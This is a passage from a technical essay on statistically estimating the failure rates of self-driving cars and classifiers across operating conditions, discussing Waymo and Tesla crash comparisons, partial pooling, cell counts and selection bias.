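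Over all eleven quarters, the adjustment reduced Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%. The advantage reversed in two quarters of 2019. The adjusted rates were 49.4 for Autopilot and 46.3 for manual driving in the second quarter, and 52.6 and 48.3 in the fourth. In the third quarter, the two rates were almost equal.

The remaining 10% advantage depends heavily on the assumed ratio of crash rates off and on freeways. Nobody had counted Autopilot's crashes separately on each type of road, and the assumed ratio makes its percentage advantage the same on both. If crashes were 2.33 times as common off freeways instead of 2.01 times, the average advantage would vanish. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, found ratios from 1.7 to 2.8 for injury crashes in five US urban areas. With those ratios, Goodall's formula gives results from 20% fewer crashes with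 Autopilot to 14% more. This range is only a guide, because Tesla counts crashes by airbag deployment and similar triggers, not injuries.

Goodall also adjusted for age, because Tesla owners are concentrated between 50 and 70 and include few young drivers, who crash most. Adjusting to match the ages of American drivers raised the estimated crash rates by about 11%. He had no separate ages for Autopilot users, so he applied the same adjustment to both modes, which doesn't change the comparison between them. The adjustment would matter in a comparison with the general public, but Goodall could not make one because Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear.

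Even on freeways, drivers may face different risks with Autopilot on than with it off. They often turn it off to change lanes or leave the freeway, which are both riskier than staying in lane. Tesla attributes a crash to Autopilot if the driver switched it off less than five seconds before impact, but this only partly corrects for the difference.

### Waymo and the time of day

Waymo's driverless taxis drive on a riskier mix of roads than most people do, so an unadjusted comparison makes them look worse. Nearly all their miles so far have been on surface streets (all roads except freeways). Scanlon and colleagues warn that a human crash rate for all roads would understate Waymo's advantage on surface streets and overstate it on freeways. Location matters at least as much as road type. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports that on surface streets, drivers in Memphis are involved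 in fatal crashes at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston.

Waymo therefore standardises the human crash rate to the mix of places where its taxis drive. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) developed the method in *Dynamic Benchmarks*. It gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of a city where the taxis drive most. The result is the number of crashes that typical local drivers would have had over the same miles. Waymo adjusted only for location in its regular public comparison, because the human mileage data were annual averages with no breakdown by time of day.

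In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues added the time of day by combining county crash and mileage records with detailed traffic counts. They covered Waymo's main service areas around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, where its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. Between midnight and 4 a.m., human crash rates were 2.0 to 4.8 times the average on weekdays and 2.7 to 6.2 times the average at weekends, depending on the place and the severity of the crash. Only 1.5% of human mileage falls in those hours, compared with four times that share of Waymo's mileage.

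Human drivers with Waymo's mix of places and times would crash at 1.41 to 1.71 times the overall human rate. Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than this matched benchmark, but would have only about 69% to 75% fewer when compared with the overall human rate. Adjusting for the mix shrank Autopilot's advantage but widened Waymo's, so an assessor can't assume that an unadjusted comparison overstates the automated system's safety.

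Waymo estimates that its cars were involved in 359 fewer injury crashes than matched human drivers would have been, 189 of them between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. The injury rate was clearly lower in every time period. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 90% less common overall, but the difference was statistically clear only between midnight and 4 a.m. and on weekday evenings after 8 p.m. Waymo may well be safer in the other periods too, such as at noon, but they had too few serious crashes to conclude anything.

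Splitting by city causes the same problem. By June 2026, Waymo reported 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the Atlanta area, where it had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had none about 15% of the time. Fatal crashes are rarer still. Scanlon and colleagues calculate that a driverless fleet with 75% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would need 0.7 to 1.9 billion freeway miles to show the difference reliably. Waymo's total on all roads is only 271 million miles.

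Riders decide when they want a taxi, so matching by time of day is fair. But Waymo partly chooses the route, and if its software avoids dangerous junctions, matching street by street would remove that benefit from the comparison, much as standardising for speed would in the earlier example. Matching by district carries less of this risk.

### An outside check

Waymo employees carried out these comparisons, but Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made an independent one, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They read reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each one. Waymo was the only company with usable mileage figures. Its cars had 64 crashes that met this standard in 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68%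 lower than that of human drivers in the same areas (95% interval 60% to 75%). Both figures exclude freeways.

| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
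| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes. Its exact 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles, so it doesn't count against the overall result.

Los Angeles accounts for 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Yet applying the human crash rates to Waymo's mix of cities gives about 192 crashes, so the standardised difference is 67%, almost the same as before. Waymo has a larger share of its miles than the human drivers do in both Phoenix, where the human crash rate is higher than in Los Angeles, and San Francisco, where it is lower. These two effects nearly cancel out.

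Teoh and colleagues could not standardise for light because they had no mileage by time of day. Darkness accounted for 41% of Waymo's crashes and 27% of human drivers' crashes, but those shares are not crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the types of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have, but it doesn't use mileage, so it has the same limitation.

The IIHS counts allow a rough check on darkness. Waymo had 0.52 crashes in the dark per million miles driven in all conditions, compared with 1.09 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate per mile driven in the dark could therefore exceed the human rate only if the share of its miles driven in the dark was less than half the human share. That is unlikely, because Waymo's fleet drives disproportionately overnight.

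Which crashes are counted affects the result more than the mix of cities does. Teoh and colleagues classed 39 of the 64 Waymo crashes as only "maybe" worth reporting, and took the cautious option of including them. Waymo's rate is well below the human rate with those crashes included, and would be 88% below it without them.

For injury crashes the difference was 81%, partly because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Anyone comparing driving skill would want to remove that advantage, but an estimate of how many people get hurt should include it, because empty cars are a consequence of driverless operation. Extra empty trips could also add traffic and offset some of the gain.

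When the same crashes were split by type, Waymo looked worse than human drivers in one group, crashes with cyclists. Its rate was 19% higher, based on three crashes, with an interval from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. In Waymo's later data, which covered more than five times as many miles, it had 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected from the human benchmark.

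## Whether conditions are alike enough to borrow from one another

Partial pooling can make an unusually dangerous cell look safer than it is, so its value depends on how alike the cells are. Several research teams have measured how often pooling helps, mostly with models that score patients or answer questions. They usually start with a data set large enough to show each group's true rate almost exactly, draw a small sample from it, and check which estimates come closest to those rates.

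### Hospital patients in small groups

Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based metrics*, studied medical classifiers, which give each patient a risk score and flag everyone above a threshold. They modeled the scores instead of counting errors, and shared information between groups defined by age, sex and race. A score shows how close a correct decision came to being wrong, so even correctly classified patients add information, which is attractive when errors are rare.

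Miller and colleagues' estimates for small groups were usually closer to the truth than estimates made from each group's data alone, but this depended on how they modeled the scores. In one simulation, the scores depended on combinations of characteristics, such as race together with age. When the model left out those combinations, its estimates of how well the classifier ranked patients were much worse than those from each group's own data. Miller and colleagues therefore check how well the model predicts held-out patients in each group, and use the group's own data where it predicts badly.

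*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses records of diabetes patients and a classifier that predicts who will return to hospital within 30 days. The researchers drew samples of 5,000 patients from about 74,000 admissions and divided them into 32 groups, using four categories of race, four of age and two of sex. Nearly half the groups had fewer than 25 patients, and eight had fewer than ten, including Hispanic women over 80, of whom there were only six.

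They estimate the rates with *lasso regression*. Write Zₐ for the rate observed in group a and σₐ² for its sampling variance. The regression predicts a rate rₐ for each group by adding effects θⱼ to a baseline. There are effects for race, age, sex and the exact combination of all three, along with a few medical facts about the group. The lasso chooses the baseline and effects that minimise

Σ (rₐ − Zₐ)²/σₐ² + λ Σ |θⱼ|

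The first sum measures how badly the predictions fit the observed rates, and the second penalises large effects. If λ is zero, the effect for each exact combination can take any value, so every prediction equals the group's own rate and there is no pooling. If λ is very large, all the effects shrink to zero and every group gets the same predicted rate. Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the regression to nine tenths of the patients, check it on the remaining tenth, and repeat this until each tenth has been used for checking.

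The lasso estimates were much more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. James and Stein's estimator and a simple form of empirical Bayes did about as well, so pooling at all mattered more than which method was used. The lasso's intervals were up to 20% narrower than the separate ones and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. The earlier model-based metrics had even narrower intervals, but these missed the true rate far too often, although Miller and colleagues had found only slight overconfidence in their own tests.

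### Language-model benchmarks

Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, tried empirical Bayes on question-answering benchmarks grouped by topic or task. They tested four small language models, including Gemma-2b. A regression first predicts a model's accuracy on each topic from the text of the questions and the model's stated confidence. The final estimate averages this prediction with the accuracy observed on the topic, giving the observed accuracy more weight when the topic has many questions or the regression fits badly.

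On multiple-choice benchmarks, the mean squared error was on average about 30% lower than with separate estimates and 20% lower than with the regression alone. The gain over separate estimates shrank slowly as the groups grew, from 19% with 10 questions per group to 14% with 50. Compared with separate estimates, the regression alone had 10% lower error with 10 questions per group but 52% higher error with 50, because more questions per topic do little to correct its bias.

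The results were less consistent when the models had to write their answers. The table gives mean squared error relative to separate estimates, so values above 1 mean that borrowing made the estimates worse.

| Benchmark | Regression alone | Empirical Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-bench text generation | 19.5 | 1.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| TriviaQA | 1.05 | 0.79 |

On BIG-bench, the separate estimates were already precise, with a typical error of about 3.2 percentage points. Using the regression alone raised this to 14 points, while empirical Bayes raised it to only 4.0. Weighting by the amount of data therefore removed most of the error that the bad regression added.

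Their version of the method would not work in a cell without failures. It estimates the sampling variance of a group's accuracy as Z(1 − Z)/n, where Z is the observed accuracy and n is the number of questions. When every answer is correct, this variance is zero, so the method treats the observed accuracy as exact and estimates an error rate of zero. The beta-binomial model avoids this problem, and so does using a common variance for all groups, as Herlihy and colleagues do.

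### The same model in other places

A cell can also borrow from the same cell in another dataset. If several companies use one pedestrian detector, results from foggy nights in one fleet may predict the error rate in fog for another fleet better than results from any number of clear days. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this. Its model has the same structure as the one with separate effects for weather and light, but uses personal characteristics instead. The method chooses the amount of shrinkage that minimises an estimate of the total squared error. Stein showed how to calculate this estimate without knowing the true rates.

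Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier on Californians and estimated its error rates by race, sex and age in 50 other states and territories. When samples were small, borrowing data from the other places typically halved the error of estimates made for each place separately, and it helped in 48 of the 50. Most of the benefit came from the shared error level and the individual effects of race, sex and age. This supports the advice to model the separate effects of darkness and rain before looking for an additional effect of the two together.

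More recent work addresses how much to pool. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the usual criteria for choosing a statistical model need a likelihood, so they can't compare a pooled model with plain separate estimates. It scores both on held-out data instead. Medical researchers have a better check, because drug companies often run two identical late-stage trials. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites evidence from such trials that shrinkage can predict results in patient subgroups better than standard estimates. A developer could similarly check whether pooled rates from one test campaign predict the failures in the next, although cells with hardly any demands would contribute little to the score.

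### Lower average error and a worse worst cell

These studies mostly judge a method by its average error over all groups. That average can fall even as the error in the most dangerous group rises, as with Stein's estimator. Suppose a detector's operating conditions form 20 cells, with 300 test demands in each. It misses 0.25% of pedestrians in 19 of the cells and 2% in the last. An assessor shrinks every rate towards the mean of 0.34%, with a prior strength of 400 demands.

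Pooling lowers the typical error in the 19 ordinary cells from 0.29 to 0.13 percentage points, but raises it in the dangerous cell from 0.81 to 1.01 points. The average squared error over all 20 cells falls by 39%, so researchers running a benchmark study would count pooling as a clear success. Yet the pooled estimate for the dangerous cell would average 1.05% over repeated tests, about half the true rate.

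A short calculation shows which cells lose. Write p for a cell's true rate, c for the group mean, n for the number of demands in the cell, m for the prior strength and s for the standard error of the cell's own rate. Shrinkage reduces the cell's expected squared error only if

|p − c| < s × √(1 + 2n/m)

With 300 demands and a strength of 400, shrinkage improves the estimate only for cells within 1.6 standard errors of the mean. The dangerous cell is about two standard errors above the mean, so shrinkage makes its estimate worse.

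Squared error is too lenient a standard for very small cells. If a cell has 20 demands and a true miss rate of 5%, its observed rate has a typical error of 4.9 points. An estimate shrunk towards 0.25% with the same strength is slightly better by this measure, with a typical error of 4.5 points, but it is too low in practically every test, usually by a factor of ten or more. Squared error doesn't reflect this bias because it penalises overestimates and underestimates equally.

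The researchers who developed these methods acknowledge the problem. Fogliato and colleagues warn that someone who cares about only some of the groups should not minimise the average error, and that their intervals guarantee coverage only on average. With 20 cells, intervals could reach 95% average coverage by always containing the true rate in 19 cells and never in the twentieth. Khodak and colleagues say their method is biased towards finding less disparity between groups, which could make a model look fairer than it is.

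Herlihy and colleagues' results for commercial speech recognition show this pull in 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers. Black men had the highest word error rates and white women the lowest, and the lasso moved both estimates towards the middle. Recordings from the same speaker are not independent, and correcting for this by counting each speaker once made the groups smaller. The pull was then stronger, so the error rate for Black men looked even closer to average.

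### Groups of two students

School testing has a similar problem with small groups. The main national assessment in the United States does not publish a state's average for a group with fewer than 62 sampled students. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) compares two ways of estimating these averages in a simulation based on the eighth-grade mathematics test, whose scores have a standard deviation of 40 points. A standard model assumes that characteristics such as race have the same effect in every state and lets only the state's general level vary. The paper's flexible model lets each effect vary between states by an amount estimated from the data.

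The table gives the average error in points, first for ten states with similar patterns of achievement and then for ten with unusual ones.

| Students sampled per group | Similar states, standard | Similar states, flexible | Unusual states, standard | Unusual states, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 6.8 | 19.3 | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| 4 to 10 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| 11 to 30 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
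| More than 30 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

In the smallest groups, which often had about two students per state, heavy pooling was far more accurate even in the unusual states. This is the best evidence here for pooling nearly empty cells. But Yavuz and Kaplan explain that their simulation placed the true averages of these groups close to the overall mean, so an estimate near that mean was bound to do well. They would not expect the same result if the true averages lay elsewhere, and an assessor doesn't know whether a detector's true error rate in fog is close to its overall rate.

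The standard model's 95% intervals contained the true average 72% of the time in the similar states and only 50% in the unusual ones. The flexible model's intervals contained it 93% of the time in both. For Asian students in Alaska, with about 26 in the sample, the standard model was off by 19 points on average, and its interval contained the true value in 2% of the simulated tests. The flexible model was off by 7 points, and its interval contained the true value in 95% of them. An assessor who saw only the standard model's narrow interval would not have known that the estimate was so far off.

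Yavuz and Kaplan then applied both models to real results from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, for native and immigrant students in 78 countries. For groups of up to 30 students, the average interval was 109 points wide with separate estimates, 79 with the flexible model and 6 with the standard one. The true averages are unknown, but the flexible model's intervals overlapped the separate ones for 97% of these groups, compared with 34% for the standard model. The flexible model's reduction of about a quarter in interval width is a plausible gain from borrowing, but the standard model's 95% reduction is suspicious for groups with so few students.

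### Waymo's crashes in four cities

Insurers face the same choice when they price a risk with a short record. They call the weight on the risk's own record its *credibility*. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applies this approach to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million driverless miles between June 2025 and April 2026. The crashes include minor ones and those that were another driver's fault. The weight on a city's own rate is w/(w + K), where w is the city's mileage and K is about 56 million miles by Jang's estimates. The weight in the beta-binomial model has the same form.

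Rates in the table are crashes per million miles. The 95% intervals use each city's own count and treat crashes as independent.

| City | Crashes | Miles (millions) | Own rate | 95% interval | Weight on own rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 | 6.2–7.9 | 0.39 | 6.1 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 | 2.4–3.4 | 0.46 | 4.4 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.2–8.3 | 0.32 | 6.1 |
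| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 8.0–12.7 | 0.12 | 6.1 |

All four pooled rates lie outside the intervals from the cities' own data. Austin had the highest crash rate, but pooling makes it look no worse than San Francisco or Los Angeles. The shrinkage is this strong because Jang measures the variation within a city by comparing crash rates across software versions and three-month periods, and those rates differ far more than they would by chance. If chance were the only source of that variation, K would be around 1 million miles and Austin's own rate would get about 90% of the weight.

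Some of that variation may be real, in which case the intervals in the table are too narrow. Some may come from the mileage, which Jang had to estimate. He divided Waymo's recent miles in proportion to each city's total since the service began, which probably gives too few miles to a newer market such as Austin. Judging by the IIHS mileage up to 2024, Austin had about 8% of the miles in 2025, not 6%, which would make its crash rate about 7.6. Jang's fuller Bayesian model, which accounts for the software version, also gives much more weight to the record of a city and version with many miles.

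Jang tested how well the models predict crashes in a new city by leaving out each of the four cities in turn. The score is the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the city's actual number of crashes, so closer to zero is better. Summed over the four cities, the score was −133 for one common rate and −28 for partial pooling. Most of the difference comes from Phoenix. The other three cities together had 7.4 crashes per million miles, so a common rate predicts about 345 crashes in Phoenix, which had 134.

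This shows convincingly that the cities differ, but it doesn't support Jang's conclusion that partial pooling beats separate rates. A model with no pooling can't make a prediction for a city without data. Partial pooling scored better than a common rate largely because it allows for differences between cities and so makes a wider forecast.

Jang also tried to learn which cities resemble one another, using a neural network to compare neighbourhoods by their roads, population and human crash records. The network rated San Francisco as very similar to Boston, for example. Using this measure of similarity gave a total score of −30, slightly worse than when the model treated all cities as exchangeable. Four cities are too few to show which approach is better. In Jang's simulations, even a correct measure of similarity needed about twelve cities for an 80% chance of beating a simpler one.

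### Forecasts that are too low

Jang's median forecasts for new cities are 0.7 crashes per million miles for Miami, 1.0 for Denver and 1.2 for Boston, all much lower than the 2.9 to 10.2 that Waymo has recorded in the four observed cities. Even the upper 95% limit for Denver, 3.9, is below the rate in every observed city except Phoenix. Cities with few dangerous junctions might have somewhat lower rates, but by Jang's own measure, Boston and Miami are most similar to San Francisco, which had 7.0.

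The forecasts are probably too low because the published formula for a new city omits the software-version effect. On the log scale, Jang's model adds this effect to a baseline, the effects of roads and weather, and a city effect. One version accounts for about 99% of the crash records, and its estimated effect of 1.81 multiplies the rate by e^1.81, or about 6.1. Restoring that factor raises the forecasts to roughly 4.2 for Miami, 6.0 for Denver and 7.2 for Boston, all within the observed range. The correction is approximate because the model estimates the baseline and the version effect together, but it is the right size to explain the gap.

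The error also affects Jang's illustration of how an insurer would update these forecasts. He treats three crashes in the first million miles as a bad start, although that rate would match Phoenix's, the lowest of the four cities. An insurer who relied on the forecasts would start with a price several times too low, then mistake an ordinary record for an alarming one. Comparing the forecasts with the raw rates would have revealed the error.

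### Protecting an unusual cell

One reply to the central objection is to borrow only where there is reason to expect similarity. In the PISA results, the effect of family background on scores varied little between countries, with a standard deviation of 9 points, while the effects of being an immigrant varied by 29 to 39 points. The flexible model could therefore borrow heavily across countries to estimate the family background effect and rely mostly on each country's own data for the immigrant effects. An ordinary hierarchical model did just as well once Yavuz and Kaplan let its effects vary by country, so the choice of which effects to share mattered more than the prior, though the prior would also have mattered with only a few countries.

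An assessor might hope to use the test results to decide which cells belong together. *Poisson Inventory Models with Many Items* (2025) describes a statistical test for a similar problem, in which shops must decide whether two kinds of book have different patterns of demand. The test fits one shared distribution to the sales, then a separate one for each kind, and takes twice the logarithm of the ratio of the second likelihood to the first. If the kinds don't differ, this figure approximately follows a chi-square distribution, so a large value is a reason to split them.

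The same idea gives almost no help with fog. When comparing two miss rates, the test statistic must exceed 3.84 to show a difference at the usual 5% level. With no misses in 20 demands in fog and 3 in 280 in rain at night, it is 0.4. Even one miss in fog, an observed rate nearly five times that in rain, would raise it only to 1.4. Two misses would be enough to exceed the threshold, but a detector that really misses 5% of people in fog would produce two or more in only about a quarter of such tests. Failing to find a difference is therefore no reason to pool the two conditions. Grouping fog with rain has to be justified on other grounds, such as how the camera works.

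Another response is to remove a cell from the pool, either through a robust mixture or by using only its own data when the pooled model predicts it badly. As with fog, this can't protect a cell with no failures. Removing a cell that does resemble the others also makes its estimate less accurate, as the errors of about 20 points in the smallest student groups show.

The simplest protection is to print each cell's raw counts and the weight on its own data beside its pooled rate. For Austin, a reader would see 74 crashes in 7.3 million miles, a pooled rate well below the city's own, and a weight of 0.12, and would know to ask why. For fog, the count of 0 failures in 20 demands would show that the low pooled limit comes from tests in other conditions.

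## How many conditions a test set can support

The methods so far apply once the cells have been chosen, but each extra cell leaves fewer failures for estimating each error rate. How many cells are worth using depends on how much the error rate changes between conditions and on how many failures the test produced.

### The best number of cells

Suppose a detector's failure rate rises linearly as visibility worsens, by a total of L from the clearest demands to the haziest. An assessor divides the visibility range into k equal cells, each containing n/k of the n test demands, and uses each cell's observed failure rate for every demand in it.

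The true rate varies by L/k within a cell. A quantity that varies evenly over a range of width w has a variance of w²/12, so using one rate for the whole cell causes an average squared error of L²/(12k²). Chance adds the variance of the observed rate, which is about pk/n when failures are rare, where p is the mean failure rate. Together,

squared error = L²/(12k²) + pk/n

More cells shrink the first term and raise the second. The total is smallest where the slope, −L²/(6k³) + p/n, is zero, which gives

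k = (L²n/(6p))^(1/3)

For a test of 10,000 demands in which the failure rate rises from 0 to 1%, L is 0.01, p is 0.005 and k is 3.2, so about three cells are best. The table gives typical errors in percentage points. The total error is the square root of the sum of the squares of its two parts.

| Cells | Error from unlike demands in a cell | Error from chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
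| 2 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Two to five cells do nearly as well as three, but twenty do worse than one overall rate. Cattaneo, Crump and colleagues (2019), in *On Binscatter*, criticise a similar habit among economists, who usually divide the data into 10 or 20 bins, whatever the sample size, when they plot the average of one quantity against another. The general formula in *Binscatter Regressions* (2019) reduces to the one above when each bin gets a single average. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) finds the same cube-root growth for bins used to compare a classifier's stated confidence with how often it is right.

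Because of the cube root, doubling the number of cells takes eight times the data. Six cells would need about 80,000 demands.

In terms of the expected number of failures, F = np, the formula is k = ((L/p)²F/6)^(1/3). A straight line that never goes below zero can rise by at most twice its mean, so k can't exceed (2F/3)^(1/3). This limit is 2.6 cells for the 25 failures in the running example and just under nine for 1,000 failures.

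### When the assumptions fail

This calculation assumes that demands are independent and spread evenly over the range of visibility, but real tests have far more demands in clear conditions than in haze. Cattaneo and colleagues describe the usual fix, putting the same number of observations in each bin. In a test of mostly clear days, however, the lowest-visibility bin would then combine fog with a lot of ordinary rain.

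The formula also minimises the average error, which may not be what a safety assessor cares about. With three cells, the expected failure rate in the haziest cell is 0.83%, but the haziest demands in that cell fail 1% of the time.

Suppose instead that the camera misses nobody until the fog reaches a threshold density near the middle of the range, and misses 1% of people in denser fog. Only the cell containing that threshold mixes conditions with different miss rates. The error from mixing falls more slowly as cells are added, and the best number of equal cells rises to about six, with a typical error of 0.24 points. An assessor who knows the threshold, perhaps from the sensor's specification, needs only two cells, with a typical error of 0.10 points.

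The four cells of the running example have natural boundaries of this kind, between day and night and between dry and wet. If the risk jumps at those boundaries, the cube-root formula is not a reason to avoid splitting there.

If the rate changed in a straight line, the assessor could fit a line to all the data instead of using cells, again with a typical error of about 0.10 points. But if a sensor fails suddenly, a fitted line would give badly wrong estimates, while cells would limit the large errors to one part of the range.

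Adding a second condition divides the same failures among more cells. If visibility and light each changed the error rate by half a percentage point, so that it still ranged from 0 to 1%, two levels of each would be best. The 50 expected failures would support about four cells in total, rather than three for each condition.

### Testing whether cells differ

An assessor can also use the data to test whether a split is needed. The *chi-squared test* of equal rates compares the number of failures in each cell, O, with E, the number expected if every cell had the overall failure rate, and adds up (O − E)²/E across the cells. When failures are rare, the passes add almost nothing to this sum. For the four cells of the running example, the statistic is 17.4. If the rates were equal, it would exceed 7.8 only 5% of the time.

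The usual rule of thumb is to have at least five expected failures per cell, and the two bad-weather cells have fewer. Combining them raises the expected count, and the test statistic is still 15.0, above the threshold of 6.0, which indicates that the rates differ.

As with fog and rain, a small statistic doesn't show that two cells are alike enough to merge. Clear nights had 10 failures in 2,500 demands and daytime rain had 6 in 1,200, so the statistic is 0.2, well below the threshold of 3.8. But the 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.37 to 3.8, so daytime rain could be nearly four times as risky as a clear night, or little more than a third as risky. If rain were twice as risky, a test of this size would detect the difference only about a third of the time.

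Splitting cells only when their error rates differ significantly is also too strict a rule, and it will leave some cells merged that would be better apart. Separate rates have a lower average squared error than a merged rate whenever the true difference is larger than about one standard error of the estimated difference, but the usual 5% test requires an observed difference of about two standard errors.

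To justify a merger, the assessor should decide in advance how large a difference would be harmless, then check that the whole interval lies within that limit. Even if the observed rates are identical, the assessor needs about 16 failures in each cell to show that the two rates are within a factor of two of each other, and about 47 to show that they are within a factor of 1.5. The running example has 10 and 6 failures, which is too few for either limit.

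### Testing for interactions

*Goodness-of-fit tests* check whether adding terms to a simple statistical model improves its fit by more than chance would. Herlihy and colleagues suggest using them to test, for example, whether a model's poor performance for Black women is explained by its poor performance for Black people and for women, or whether the combination adds further errors. The answer could guide which data to collect next.

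For the detector, adding the interaction between weather and light gives a test statistic of 0.65 against a threshold of 3.8, which is no evidence of an interaction. But the 95% interval for the size of the interaction runs from 0.09 to 2.8. Bad weather at night could be almost three times as risky as the separate effects imply, and this test would probably not have detected it.

In their hospital data, Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable difference between groups in the false negative rate, the share of returning patients whom the classifier failed to flag. Because the intervals were wide, they correctly concluded that the samples were too small to settle whether the classifier served every group equally well.

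An assessor can sometimes tell before running a test that it cannot support a claim about each condition. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) studied whether giving a model personal details, such as sex or age, improves its predictions for every group. They derived a minimum probability of error for a standard test from the group sizes, the number of personal details and the size of the benefit. In several real datasets this minimum was so high that no result could have justified a claim about each group.

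### The cost of checking every cell

Detecting that some cells differ takes less data than estimating every rate. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, calculates how many bins such a test can use. His example has 5,000 outcomes that should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 but have 50 slight waves in their density. With 50 bins, each bin covers exactly one wave, so the highs and lows cancel. With too many bins, random variation hides the pattern. The test can use at most 303 bins if the probabilities of a false alarm and a miss must add up to no more than 10%.

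The limit of 303 is based on 5,000 outcomes, but in a test for unequal failure rates, the number of failures takes the place of the number of outcomes. At an error rate of 0.25%, a detector would need two million demands to produce 5,000 failures.

Supporting a claim about the worst cell takes much more data. In *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023), Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues prove that the number of random samples needed to reliably detect whether any group departs from the average by a set amount grows at least in proportion to the number of groups. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 cells, which raises that minimum about a thousandfold.

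Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose a weaker claim, about the average gap among the worst-off share of groups. The number of samples it requires grows only with the square root of the number of groups, which is a factor of 32 for 1,024 cells. If testers can choose which groups to sample, the requirement no longer depends on the number of groups, but it grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the gap to detect. For a gap of half a percentage point, 1/ε⁴ is 1.6 billion. The result is therefore more useful for large gaps in fairness than for small error rates, and the weaker claim could hold even if one cell is very dangerous.

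### Cells chosen after seeing the failures

Engineers often find weak conditions by looking for something the failures have in common. This is a good way to find bugs, but it overstates the error rate of the condition they find.

Suppose a detector misses 0.25% of pedestrians in each of 20 cells, with 500 test demands per cell. The cell with the most failures will have 3.7 on average, an apparent miss rate of 0.74%, which is about three times the true rate. In about one test in six, that cell will have at least five failures, and its ordinary 95% confidence interval will lie entirely above the true rate.

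Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, describe it for the best of several treatments or models, and it works the same way for the worst of several cells. Medical researchers face it when they search a trial for patients whom a drug harms. According to *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026), the estimated effect in such a group is biased towards the extreme, and an interval calculated as if researchers had chosen the group beforehand contains the true effect too rarely.

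The problem is worse when engineers invent the cell as well as choosing it. Suppose each image in the example of three failures in rain or fog at night also has ten recorded yes-or-no features, such as whether there is a parked car, and each feature is present in half of all images. The three failures have a 94% probability of matching on at least one feature by chance alone. An engineer could then define a cell around that feature that contains all three failures but only half the demands, which doubles the apparent error rate.

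Choosing cells after the test can also make a system look safer than it is. If the maker of the 20-cell detector removes the worst-looking cell from the ODD, the error rate in the remaining data falls from 0.25% to about 0.22% on average, even though the detector is equally good everywhere.

The simplest remedy is to collect new data. The engineers can search the old data however they like, then fix the definition of the cell and estimate its rate from demands they have not yet seen. If they can't collect more, they can set aside part of the original test for the estimate. According to *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), an advantage of splitting is that the search can be informal and needs no special formula. However, the data used for the search contribute nothing to the final estimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that intervals become wider and that the search may pick the wrong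 candidate. If a test with 25 failures were split in half, each half would have about 12, and a rare cell might have none in the half used for the estimate.

Other corrections use all the data. If the assessor listed the 20 cells beforehand, each interval can use a stricter confidence level, so that all 20 contain their true rates at least 95% of the time. For a cell with five failures in 500, this lowers the bottom of the interval from 0.33% to 0.16%, so the interval now includes the true rate of 0.25%. Zrnic and Fithian's method makes a smaller correction when one candidate stands out clearly, and it also allows for dependence between candidates. *Valuing Winners* lists empirical Bayes as a remedy because its shrinkage counteracts the exaggeration. None of these methods can properly correct the result for a cell that an engineer invented while looking at the failures, because nobody knows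 how many other cells the engineer might have invented.

### Demands that fail together

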